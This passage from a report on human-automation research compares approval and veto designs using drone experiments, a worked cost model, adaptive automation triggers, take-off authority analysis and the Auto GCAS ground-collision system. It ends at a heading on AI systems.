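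Wickens wrote in 2013 that the trade-off between routine performance and response to failure was "far from inevitable". His 2010 meta-analysis with Li and others had found that more automation could improve routine work without necessarily harming the response to failure. He thought that intuitive displays, training in the automation's logic, and training to expect surprises might explain why the trade-off does not always appear. Licensed nuclear operators may have fared better than student volunteers because they have much more training.

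### An approver's attention and a veto holder's

The volunteers in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study had a role closer to vetoing actions than to approving them, because the automation carried on without them and a fault got through if they did nothing. The result applies fairly directly to a person who has to catch a steady machine's rare bad action while busy with something else. A veto window with a clear announcement should help, because the volunteers had to find the faults the automation missed without any prompt. It helps less if the machine announces so many sound actions that the person stops reading the announcements.

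Requiring approval protects against a supervisor who is asleep or out of the room, but not against one who has come to expect good proposals and approves them without reading. The lapses in attention that Mackworth measured matter more for a veto than for an approval, because a lapse only delays an approval.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) offers some direct support for keeping a decision with the person. In a simulation, the computer either found and identified a target and left the weapon release to the pilot, or carried out the whole sequence. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release. The study did not test letting pilots veto the release, so it is evidence that having a decision to make keeps people alert, but not that approval does so better than a veto.

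Approval and veto fall on the same side of the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis. In both designs the machine has already chosen the action, so the person loses the generation effect, the memory benefit of producing an answer oneself. A design that analyses the options and leaves the person to choose would fall on the other side. If the boundary is real, an approver who suddenly has to work without the computer is also likely to be out of practice, and may be no better prepared than someone who held a veto.

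The meta-analysis counted takeover only after a complete breakdown, when people know they have to act. An approver more often faces a machine that works normally but proposes something wrong, with no breakdown to alert them. Olson and Sarter's descents are better evidence about that case, but they had no veto group.

The two designs also differ in what people can do between decisions. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Doing other tasks is easier in highly automated cars than with adaptive cruise control, which still requires drivers to pay attention to the road. The evidence on partial automation is less settled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) noted that earlier studies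 disagreed about whether it changes drivers' workload or makes them look away from the road more.

Someone who does other work between decisions has to work out the current situation again at each one, much as the operators Bainbridge described did before a shift. None of these experiments varied the length of a veto window, so they don't show how long this takes.

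## Approval and veto compared: direct experiments and a cost calculation

Only a few experiments have given people the same task under both management by consent and management by exception, and the main ones concern drones. Armed forces wanted to fly more drones with fewer operators, so researchers tested whether an operator supervising several drones should approve each action or only veto the wrong ones.

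### Up to four simulated aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise between one and four simulated aircraft by manual control, by consent or by exception, with decision aids of differing accuracy. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that consent produced the best performance and the best situation awareness. It is easy to see why a helpful aid would beat manual control, but less obvious why consent would beat exception, which demands even less of the operator.

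Cummings and Mitchell thought the experiment could not settle this because it assigned one level of automation to the whole job, a practice the Defense Science Board also criticised. An operator might benefit from approving targets but not from approving turns.

Accounts of the follow-up work conflict. Cummings and Mitchell write that a subsequent study found no difference between the designs. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, describes a 2004 study by Ruff and colleagues in which management by exception led to higher workload and poorer performance than management by consent. He adds that the participants usually answered before the automation acted, so they had little experience of it acting without an answer.

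### Pictures with a 15-second timer

Wasson (2005), in *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload*, varied both the design and the number of drones per operator, expecting the best number to depend on the design. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, appear to report the same study. Reynolds later reused one of its missions and gives Wasson's results for comparison. Participants judged 89% of the drone's pictures correctly under consent and 88% under exception. They took 4.6 seconds per picture under consent and 6.0 under exception, perhaps because some let the computer's timer run.

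Reynolds's own experiment had 24 students, eight training as pilots, eight as air traffic controllers and eight in human factors. Each student flew one mission under each design, in random order. At 15 points along the route, the drone sent back a picture of ground vehicles, and a target recogniser drew red boxes around those it classed as threats. The recogniser was right 80% of the time, and the student had to correct its mistakes. Under consent, nothing happened to a picture until the student accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the computer processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the student did so first or pressed a button that restarted the timer. The students also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a status light that changed colour.

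Accuracy was almost identical, at 95.5% under consent and 95.6% under exception, and students took 3.5 and 3.7 seconds per picture. Their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly. The results were probably similar because students answered in about a quarter of the time allowed and none let the timer run out more than once, so in practice they were approving pictures in both missions. There was a $100 prize for the best performer, and several students found the tasks simple. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare when operators are too busy or too bored to answer.

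### Four armed drones

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, used a harder task. Twelve people, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four armed drones in two simulated 30-minute missions. Each mission had 19 targets, which the drones had to hit within short time windows. Orders changed 7 times in the quiet mission and 13 times in the busy one.

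Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer listed the schedule in a table, and at the next it drew the schedule as a coloured timeline. At the third, "active", it also highlighted moments when several drones would need attention at once and recommended postponing a target. At the fourth, "super active", the computer armed and fired the weapons itself after displaying a countdown of up to 30 seconds, during which the operator could veto the action.

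The veto group had the shortest total waiting time, meaning the time drones spent needing attention without getting it. In the busy mission, it scored significantly higher than the active group but not significantly higher than the other two groups. The active group, which did worst, spent too long trying to perfect the schedule and kept requesting postponements until the last moment while other drones waited.

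This result does not clearly favor veto over approval. The active group's computer recommended schedule changes, but operators still had to arm and fire each weapon by hand. The researchers left out levels 3 and 5 because they thought them similar to levels 4 and 6, so nobody in the experiment approved a shot that the computer had prepared. The active group had trouble because its tool tempted people to replan, which a simple approval button would not do.

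The veto group also received better ratings for awareness of the current situation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. But one of the two indicators used for that rating was how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. A computer that fires by itself removes one of the main causes of such waits, even if the operator is not paying attention. The researchers also tested awareness with questions during the missions, but discarded those scores because they did not match the observers' ratings.

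The experiment produced only eight attacks on targets that operators should have spared, seven of them in the busy mission, and the differences between levels were nowhere near significant (p = 0.878). The manual group was also among the worst. The executive summary nonetheless includes a warning that the veto design led to more of these errors, and Cummings and Mitchell report that the veto group showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer does without checking it. Such bias is plausible with a weapon that fires unless the operator objects, but eight errors among twelve people are too few to establish it.

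Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the quiet mission and 72% in the busy one, far more than the time operators spent giving commands or finishing with another drone. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included such waits in a model of how many drones one person can control, and the predicted number fell by up to 67%. Even under management by exception, which should spare the operator most routine commands, lost awareness alone cut the number by 36%. A veto design can therefore reduce an operator's work, but there is still a limit to how many drones one person can supervise.

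### The cost of a proposal nobody answers

In Reynolds's experiment, participants responded to almost every picture, so it hardly mattered what the computer would have done without a response. A short calculation, made for this report and not taken from the studies above, can show when it does matter.

Suppose a warehouse computer proposes orders for new stock and a manager supervises it. Five quantities describe the situation:

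- *p* is the chance that a proposed order is bad.
- *H* is the harm a bad order does.
- *B* is the benefit of a good order.
- *u* is the share of proposals that nobody answers.
- *W* is the average cost per proposal of waiting for approval, including the manager's time, beyond any cost that a veto design also has.

Under management by exception, a manager who reads an order and lets it go ahead has answered it, even without pressing a button. So *u* counts only the proposals that nobody looks at in time. For now, assume that *u* is the same under both designs, as is the probability *d* that a manager who looks at a bad order catches it. Assume also that the manager never refuses a good order.

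Under consent, the manager looks at a share (1 − u) of the proposals. A fraction p of those are bad, and the manager misses a fraction (1 − d) of the bad ones, which costs (1 − u)p(1 − d)H per proposal on average. The computer never places the orders that nobody answers. The bad ones among them do no harm, but the good ones, a share u(1 − p) of all proposals, each lose the benefit B. Adding the cost of waiting gives:

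Cost of consent = (1 − u)p(1 − d)H + u(1 − p)B + W

Under exception, the manager misses the same errors among the orders he looks at. The computer also places every order that nobody answers, including the bad ones, which are a share up of all proposals. No good order is lost, so:

Cost of exception = (1 − u)p(1 − d)H + upH

The first term is the same in both lines and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

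Cost of exception − cost of consent = upH − u(1 − p)B − W

Consent costs less when this difference is positive, which means when:

u[pH − (1 − p)B] > W

The expression in square brackets is the average net harm of letting an unexamined order through. Multiplying it by u gives the average net harm per proposal. Requiring consent is worthwhile only if this average exceeds the cost of waiting for it.

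Suppose that one order in a hundred is bad (p = 0.01), a good order is worth £1 (B = 1), nobody looks at a fifth of the proposals (u = 0.2), and waiting costs 50p per proposal (W = 0.5). If the goods are perishable and a bad order costs £1,000, the left side is 0.2 × (10 − 0.99) = 1.802. This is more than 0.5, so consent saves about £1.30 per proposal. If the supplier takes the goods back and a bad order costs only £100, the left side is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.002, and exception is cheaper by almost 50p per proposal.

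With the same figures, nobody looks at 200 out of 1,000 proposals, of which 2 are bad and 198 are good.

| Cost over 1,000 proposals | Consent, either value of H | Exception, H = £1,000 | Exception, H = £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders nobody looked at | £0 | £2,000 | £200 |
| Good orders never placed | £198 | £0 | £0 |
| Waiting for approval | £500 | £0 | £0 |
| Total, leaving out errors the manager looked at and missed | £698 | £2,000 | £200 |

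With these values of p, B, u and W, the two designs cost the same when a bad order costs £349. For perishable goods, consent is better unless the manager looks at more than about 5.5% of the proposals, in which case a veto is better.

If pH is smaller than (1 − p)B, the expression in brackets is negative, and exception is cheaper even when waiting costs nothing. This happens when p is below B/(H + B). For the returnable goods that threshold is just under 1%, so at an error rate of 1% consent had almost no advantage even before counting the cost of waiting.

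### When approvers catch more, or fewer

If the manager answers every proposal, u and the left side of the formula are both zero. Consent then costs W more and prevents no additional harm unless it makes people catch more of the bad proposals.

It might do that, or it might do the opposite if approval becomes routine. To allow for either, let d₁ be the share of bad proposals that people catch when they look at them under consent, and d₂ the share they catch when they look at them under exception. The errors that slip past the manager no longer cancel out, and the condition becomes:

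u[pH − (1 − p)B] + (1 − u)p(d₁ − d₂)H > W

When the manager answers everything, this reduces to p(d₁ − d₂)H > W. With perishable goods at £1,000, approval has to raise the catch rate by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 60% to over 65%. With returnable goods at £100, the increase has to be more than 50 points, which seems very unlikely when only the button changes.

If nobody looks at a fifth of the proposals, consent remains the cheaper design for perishable goods unless approvers catch at least 16 percentage points fewer bad orders than veto holders. Because consent stops unread orders from going through, it can make up for some carelessness by approvers. For returnable goods, consent would be cheaper only if approvers caught about 62 points more than veto holders.

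The drone experiments provide little information about d₁ and d₂. Wasson's and Reynolds's participants were almost equally accurate under both designs, but accuracy here combines bad proposals caught with good ones accepted, and Reynolds's students hardly used the exception design. Olson and Sarter's pilots often missed conflicts while managing by consent, so d₁ can be low, but their results don't show whether d₂ would have been lower. Designers need catch rates measured in their own kind of work, as researchers have begun to do with users of AI agents.

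The share of orders that go unanswered can also differ between approval and veto. An order waiting for approval can still be answered after lunch, whereas a veto window may have closed by then. When orders can wait, some that would have been lost under consent are only late, which costs less, so the formula above underestimates the advantage of consent.

### Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures*, had used expected values to study the related question of whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting and responding to a failure. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

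Their method needs the probability of a failure, the costs and benefits of right and wrong responses, and the miss and false alarm rates of both the person and the machine. The miss rate is the chance of doing nothing about a real failure, and the false alarm rate is the chance of responding when nothing is wrong. A machine that misses fewer failures than a person but raises more false alarms is the better choice if the expected benefit of catching the extra failures exceeds the expected cost of the extra false alarms. When failures are rare, the comparison favours whichever of the two raises fewer false alarms, because nothing is wrong in almost every case.

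The warehouse calculation fits this method if a bad order counts as the failure and blocking it as the response. Compared with consent, exception misses an additional share u of the bad orders, because it places orders that nobody reviewed. Consent raises false alarms by blocking an additional share u of the good orders. The comparison is then between upH and u(1 − p)B, which is the formula without W.

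The warehouse calculation therefore adds the cost of waiting. In it, the two designs make different errors because some proposals go unanswered. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method makes a more general assumption about people, that they may refuse good proposals as well as accept bad ones. People refused good proposals in Reynolds's experiment, where some students said they would not risk targeting a friendly vehicle even when they had little doubt. If people refuse more good proposals under one design than under the other, the cost of the extra refusals should be added to that design's total.

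Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A loss of £1,000 once in a hundred orders has the same expected value as a loss of £10 million once in a million, although only the second could bankrupt the warehouse. A firm that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to require consent even where a veto has the better expected value.

### Reversibility, time and frequency

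Being able to reverse an action lowers H, but only if someone notices the mistake. Suppose a bad order for perishables still costs £1,000 if nobody notices it, but a manager who spots it the same day can cancel it for £20. If managers cancel nine bad orders in ten, the average harm falls to £118 (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000), and exception is cheaper under the earlier figures. If they cancel only half, the average is £510 and consent is cheaper. The two methods cost the same when managers cancel about two-thirds. That rate is hard to reach, because these are orders that nobody looked at when the computer announced them.

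A designer can improve the odds of catching a wrong order in time by sending a daily list of orders or by allowing longer for cancellation. Neither helps with an action that can't be undone, such as dumping fuel, so H has to be the full harm.

The missed benefit can also be irreversible, as when a missile gets through. If B is 1,000 lives and H is 10, roughly the scale of the MIT estimates for missile defence, the threshold B/(H + B) is about 99%. With equal catch rates, consent would then save lives only if more than 99% of the computer's proposed launches were wrong. The share of wrong launches would be higher where friendly flights far outnumber missiles, as over Iraq in 2003.

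When an action is urgent, each second of waiting does more harm, so W rises. People also answer fewer proposals in time, which raises u, and read those they do answer less carefully, which lowers the catch rates. A higher W favours exception, but a higher u favours consent if unexamined actions do more harm than good on average. Urgency is therefore a good reason to choose exception if the delay itself causes harm, but a poor one if the supervisor is merely in a hurry. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study leaned towards exception under time pressure and for less critical tasks, which is roughly consistent with the formula if W is high or H is low.

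Designers of veto systems can also choose how much time to allow. A longer window lets people look at more proposals, but it also delays every good action. Reynolds allowed 15 seconds, which was ample for students who needed under four. A warehouse could allow vetoes until the end of the day, since an order placed at five o'clock is usually as good as one placed at noon.

The frequency of automated prompts matters because operators have limited attention. Mitchell and colleagues' veto group could expect a countdown before each arming and each firing. With 19 targets, that meant up to 38 countdowns in half an hour, or about one every 47 seconds, while they also replanned routes and answered messages. This may be why they had as little spare attention as the group that did everything by hand. Cummings, Clare and Hart, in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*,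 varied how often automation proposed new plans for a group of unmanned vehicles because they were concerned that working with the automation to correct its mistakes could overload the operator.

If the warehouse manager can properly review 100 orders a day and the computer proposes 100, u can be close to zero. If the computer proposes 500, u rises to 0.8. The formula then strongly favours consent for perishable goods, but consent would leave 400 orders a day unplaced. Under a veto, the computer would place all 400, including about four bad ones.

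The manager is better off requiring approval only where H is high. Suppose 80 of the 500 orders are for perishable goods. Those can wait for approval, and the manager has time to read them all. The computer can place the other 420 and give the manager a day to cancel them. If nobody cancels any, the expected cost is about £400 a day, from four bad orders at £100 each. This works only if the computer can tell perishable goods from returnable ones, since a perishable order it puts in the wrong group goes ahead without approval.

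## Adaptive automation: changing the level during a task

A warehouse can require approval for perishable goods and allow a veto for the rest for years, but in other jobs the best division of work between people and automation changes within the hour. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) uses the example of two functions on an airliner, steering along the route and following the planned climb or descent. Pilots usually handle both during take-off, automate the vertical one during the climb and both in cruise, and may take one back to land. If each function had to be assigned permanently, a designer could automate neither, either one or both, and Inagaki considers none of these designs practical.

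Designers had long assigned each function permanently to a person or a machine, often using the Fitts list of 1951, which compares what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) with what machines do better (repetitive work, applying force quickly and precisely). But a person who does a task better than a machine at the start of a shift may do it worse after ten hours, or when three other tasks arrive at once.

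William Rouse, an American engineer, encountered the same problem in a US Air Force project that began in 1974 and explored artificial intelligence for cockpits. His team found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable actions that conflicted with each other. The Fitts list did not help the team decide who should do what, and Rouse began to ask why a task had to belong to only one of them when either could do it acceptably. In 1988 he proposed that a machine should help more as a person's workload approaches the point where performance would suffer, and that the help should become easier to use as the person gets busier. Prinzel quotes these criteria in a review for NASA, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003).

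Early work on changing the level of automation during a task was conceptual, and experiments followed once the US Navy funded a research programme, according to Raja Parasuraman's history in the 2013 article by Hancock and colleagues. The psychologist Mark Scerbo then asked what communication and training people would need to work with automation that changes its role. Kaber and Endsley later tested whether the choice of level and the timing of the change affect people differently.

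### Who changes the level

Automation is adaptive if the system changes the level when it detects a trigger, and adaptable if the person decides when to change it. An autopilot that a busy pilot switches on is adaptable. It would be adaptive if it switched itself on after detecting that the pilot was overloaded. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call an arrangement hybrid if either the system or the person can change the level within set limits.

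Adaptable automation is easier to predict because its level changes only when the person asks. Rouse objected that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for asking. He argued that anyone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

The experiments Inagaki reviews support both operator-controlled and automatic switching. In a 1991 experiment, volunteers managed a set of resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a tracking task. In later experiments, automatic switching could be more useful when workload changed abruptly, and tired volunteers were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. A rested operator with a predictable workload may therefore be the best judge of when to use automation.

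*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a test of a hybrid system on a simulated robotic arm. The system normally changed the level of automation itself, but operators could override its choice if they had time. The researchers compared the hybrid with fixed, adaptive and adaptable versions and reported that it improved performance.

### What can trigger a change

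The simplest trigger is a critical event that designers have identified in advance, such as an incoming missile. The system only has to detect the event, not measure anything about the person. It can then take over at once, prepare an action and wait for approval, or take over minor display work so that the person can concentrate. Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, has one mode that defends the ship without the operator, because there may be too little time for the operator to react, and another that prepares the weapon but requires an operator to press the fire button.

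Designers who use an event trigger assume that the event makes every operator too busy, but an experienced operator may still have time to spare, and a novice may have been overloaded before the event. The trigger also misses operators who are struggling for reasons other than the listed events.

A system can instead measure performance and provide help when errors or response times pass a limit. Scerbo objected that such a system is "entirely reactive", since the person must do badly before it responds. One solution is to monitor a less important task, which people tend to neglect first. In 2002, a group including Kaber and Prinzel tried this with air traffic controllers, using performance on a secondary task to decide when to automate some of the controllers' information processing.

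Performance triggers can also make people uncomfortable. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) reviews experiments in which people sometimes felt more workload, fatigue and anxiety under performance-triggered automation than under event-triggered or adaptable automation. She suggests that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. An operator who is already correcting a small error may not want a computer to intervene.

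In a highly automated process, the supervisor may do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. Glenn Wilson, another contributor to the article by Hancock and colleagues, recommends physiological signals for such jobs. Sensors record brain, heart and eye activity, and a program trained on earlier recordings estimates the operator's state. When it detects overload, the system can take over some tasks. If the signals suggest that the operator is losing concentration, it may be better to give them more to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person within "a band of 'proper' workload", because too little work can be as dangerous as too much.

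Sensors can be expensive or respond to momentary fluctuations, and some operators dislike being monitored all day. Physiological measures may also become less informative when people are very busy, which is when they most need help. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn found that under heavy air traffic, pupil diameter was about the same with fixed manual control as with fixed automation. He thought this might be a ceiling effect, meaning that the pupils could not widen much further.

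Models of the operator can predict trouble before there are signs of it. One type compares a pilot's actions with scripts for known plans. Lowering the landing gear, for example, would fit a plan to land. If an action fits no known plan, another program checks it for errors. A second type treats waiting tasks as customers in a queue that one person has to serve. A third predicts which tasks will interfere with each other, such as two that require listening to speech. But these models can be wrong about a particular person. One based on an average operator would bring in automation too late for people who are already overloaded and too early for people with attention to spare.

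Designers can combine triggers. Veyrié and colleagues' proposed assistant for air traffic controllers uses traffic, task load and signs of the controller's readiness, both current and forecast for the near future. Combining them may prevent the assistant from reacting to one noisy signal, but the controller has more to understand when the level changes.

### Ten minutes at the gauges

Adaptive automation can also return work to people to keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three 30-minute sessions. The tasks were much the same mix of tracking, fuel management and automated engine gauges as in the 1993 experiment on steady automation.

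In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges for 10 minutes and then returned them to the automation. The researchers called this the model-based group, although the model only switched everyone to manual control at the same time and for the same period. In a performance-based group, the system handed the gauges only to volunteers whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The comparison groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

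All the groups detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more than the comparison groups, even though the gauge task was automated again. The return to manual control did not have to be tailored to the individual to be useful, which helps designers who lack a reliable way to measure attention.

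It is less clear why it worked. Volunteers who handled the gauges may have learned what a fault looked like, realised that faults needed attention, or benefited from a change of activity. The comparison groups had no interruption, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Because a good autopilot rarely fails, a pilot who takes over for ten minutes might see no faults.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), people worked on a changing control task and a secondary monitoring task. A computer automated the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and people controlled it by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these nine combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

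The level of automation affected situation awareness and performance in the control task more than the share of time under automation did. Low-level automation produced the best performance. Intermediate levels improved awareness, but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard people found the control task and how well they did on the monitoring task. They did better at monitoring when the computer handled the control task for longer.

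The benefits did not simply add up, because low-level automation did not work best with the longest automated periods. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level from one experiment and the best timing from another will make the best combination. The results also complicate the idea that more manual work keeps people alert. In the 1996 experiment, a period of manual work on the gauges improved later monitoring of the same gauges, whereas in this experiment less manual work on the main task left more attention for a different task.

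Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation had moderate average benefits over fixed automation or manual control. Performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.60, and perceived workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations. Triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, and performance triggers produced the smallest and least consistent. The figures are approximate and come from a short conference paper, some of whose summaries need checking. For example, Johnson reports that intermediate automation improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but Kaber and Endsley did not find this.

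In *Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) also concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance. They found that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures too, but described the research on this as limited.

### Approval or veto for the switch

Whatever triggers it, a change in the level of automation can work by consent or by exception. Under consent, a computer that detects a controller's rising workload might offer to take over routine messages and wait for approval. Under exception, it might announce that it will take them over in ten seconds unless the controller declines. A 1993 experiment found a slight disadvantage for automation that took over without the person's approval, compared with automation that left the final decision to the person.

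The consequences of silence also depend on who is getting the work. If a computer takes over messages because a busy controller has not answered, the messages are still handled. But if it also treats silence as consent to hand them back, a controller who missed the announcement will not know to resume, and the messages may go unhandled. It is therefore safer for the computer to keep working until the controller confirms the handover, provided it can still do the job.

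The rule for changing the level is separate from the rule for actions at the new level. Veyrié and colleagues' assistant has a manual mode, a "Proactive-Light" mode in which it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and a "Proactive-Strong" mode in which it acts and notifies the controller, who can veto. After a change from light to strong, the controller's silence allows an action instead of blocking it. A controller who missed the change might ignore a proposal, thinking this would block it. The level can also change in the other direction, as when an AI agent falls back to asking its user.

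### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki argues that a machine should sometimes have the authority to act without approval, and gives the example of an engine failure during take-off. Pilots know the decision speed, V1, in advance. If the engine fails below V1, they should stop, and if it fails at or above V1, they should take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but near V1 pilots may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin stopping.

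If V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots each second, a pilot alerted at 80 knots has 15 seconds before V1, and a pilot alerted at 136 knots has 1 second.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It allows for false alerts from the sensor and for pilots who hesitate or misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure. It also assigns losses to wrong and late decisions. He then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot is in charge with the expected loss when the computer is in charge.

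An invented example shows how the comparison between the computer and the pilot can change with speed. In this example, one alert in five is false. A needless stop does 1 unit of harm at low speed and 10 near V1, where hard braking is riskier, and running off the end of the runway does 1,000. The computer stops after every alert below V1, while the pilot recognises half of the false alerts and continues the takeoff.

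At low speed, the computer's expected loss per alert is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the pilot's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because a few seconds' hesitation does no harm. Near V1, the computer's expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The pilot's expected loss from needless stops is 0.1 × 10 = 1, but if the pilot also hesitates and stops too late once in 100 alerts, that adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, for a total of 11. The pilot is better than the computer near V1 only if such late stops happen less than once in 1,000 alerts.

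Inagaki's own analysis reached a similar result. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. He concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

This contradicts the principle Billings championed, that the person responsible for a flight must keep final authority over it. Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that adaptive automation, as it then stood, was "a potentially serious threat" to that authority. Inagaki replies that authority is of little use to a pilot who has no time to exercise it.

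He also considered whether a better display would let the pilot stay in charge. Pilots who see "Engine failure" must work out whether to stop or go, and a display that read "Abort" or "Go" would save them that step. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. The case for giving the computer authority still depends on a sensor that rarely gives false alerts, because a false alert near V1 would cause a high-speed stop that the pilot had no authority to prevent.

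Inagaki thinks a computer could also act without asking when a pilot's intention is obvious. Shortly before the 757 hit a mountain near Cali, its crew responded to a ground warning by applying full thrust and climbing, but left the speed brakes extended. No pilot would want the brakes extended during such a climb, so a computer that retracted them would have helped the crew do what they intended.

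### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots now fly with a system that takes control in an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to detect when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. It first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot, as Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

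Auto GCAS is adaptive automation triggered by a critical event, and Inagaki places it at level 6 of the 1978 scale. It takes control by exception, because the computer takes over when the pilot does not respond. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog. Requiring the pilot's approval would defeat its purpose, because the pilot may be disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious from the force of a turn.

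Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people, a test official told DefenceTalk. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. One series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries over 141 flight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots. In the first case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive a split second before impact. In a later case, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*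 page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions in the F-16, and that the F-35 received it from 2019.

The developers compiled these counts, which cover only successes. A full assessment would also need to include the crashes the system failed to prevent and the recoveries pilots did not want. Even so, the individual saves are convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft plainly needed the intervention.

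Auto GCAS also avoids much of the alarm-timing problem that Dekker and Woods described for air traffic controllers. An alarm must leave a person time to understand the situation, but an automatic recovery needs only enough time for the aircraft to pull up, so it can wait until almost the last moment, when few pilots would still be flying towards the ground on purpose. A needless pull-up usually does little harm compared with a crash, and the pilot gets control back within seconds.

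### What switching costs

Few tasks have a trigger for changing the level of automation as clear as approaching the ground. Inagaki describes an operator who thinks the condition for a change has been met when a slightly different one has. The automation then does something unexpected, and the operator wonders what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call this an automation surprise. A more sophisticated trigger may detect the need for help more accurately, but the operator will also find it harder to predict.

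People may also be wrong about whether they or the automation is in control. For example, another vehicle may cut in between a car using adaptive cruise control and the car ahead. If the driver believes the system is already following the new vehicle when it is still measuring the distance to the old one, he may not brake. The driver needs a display of which vehicle the system is following, because a light showing that cruise control is on would look the same in both cases.

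A system that changes modes by itself creates more occasions for pilot and autopilot to work against each other, as they did in an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot treated this as a disturbance and pushed the nose up harder, and the aircraft crashed. This was not adaptive automation, because a pilot had selected the mode.

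Preventing these misunderstandings takes work. The operator can tell the computer what he plans to do, which gives both a more accurate picture but adds to his workload. The computer can instead predict his actions from a model, which saves him effort but can cause new surprises when the model is wrong. If the computer decides when to change the level, the operator may have to check those decisions in addition to doing the task that the automation was supposed to make easier.

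Each change also interrupts the task, and a trigger that is too sensitive can switch a task back and forth. In a 1995 experiment that alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. The ten-minute return to manual control in the 1996 experiment helped, so the length of each period seems to matter. A designer could set a minimum time between changes, though help would then sometimes come a little late.

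Johnson found little evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves people's skills over the long term. Only two of her 35 studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline, possibly because the automation had done the hardest parts.

Veyrié and colleagues limit the risks by confining their assistant to support tasks and leaving the separation of aircraft to controllers. They also held workshops with experienced controllers on how to time changes and how far ahead to announce them. The paper describes the design but does not report a test of its effect on performance. Confining the assistant to support tasks makes a confusing change less dangerous, but it also rules out using the assistant in emergencies like those that Auto GCAS handles, where a person may be unable to respond in time.

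## How AI systems propose, act and report

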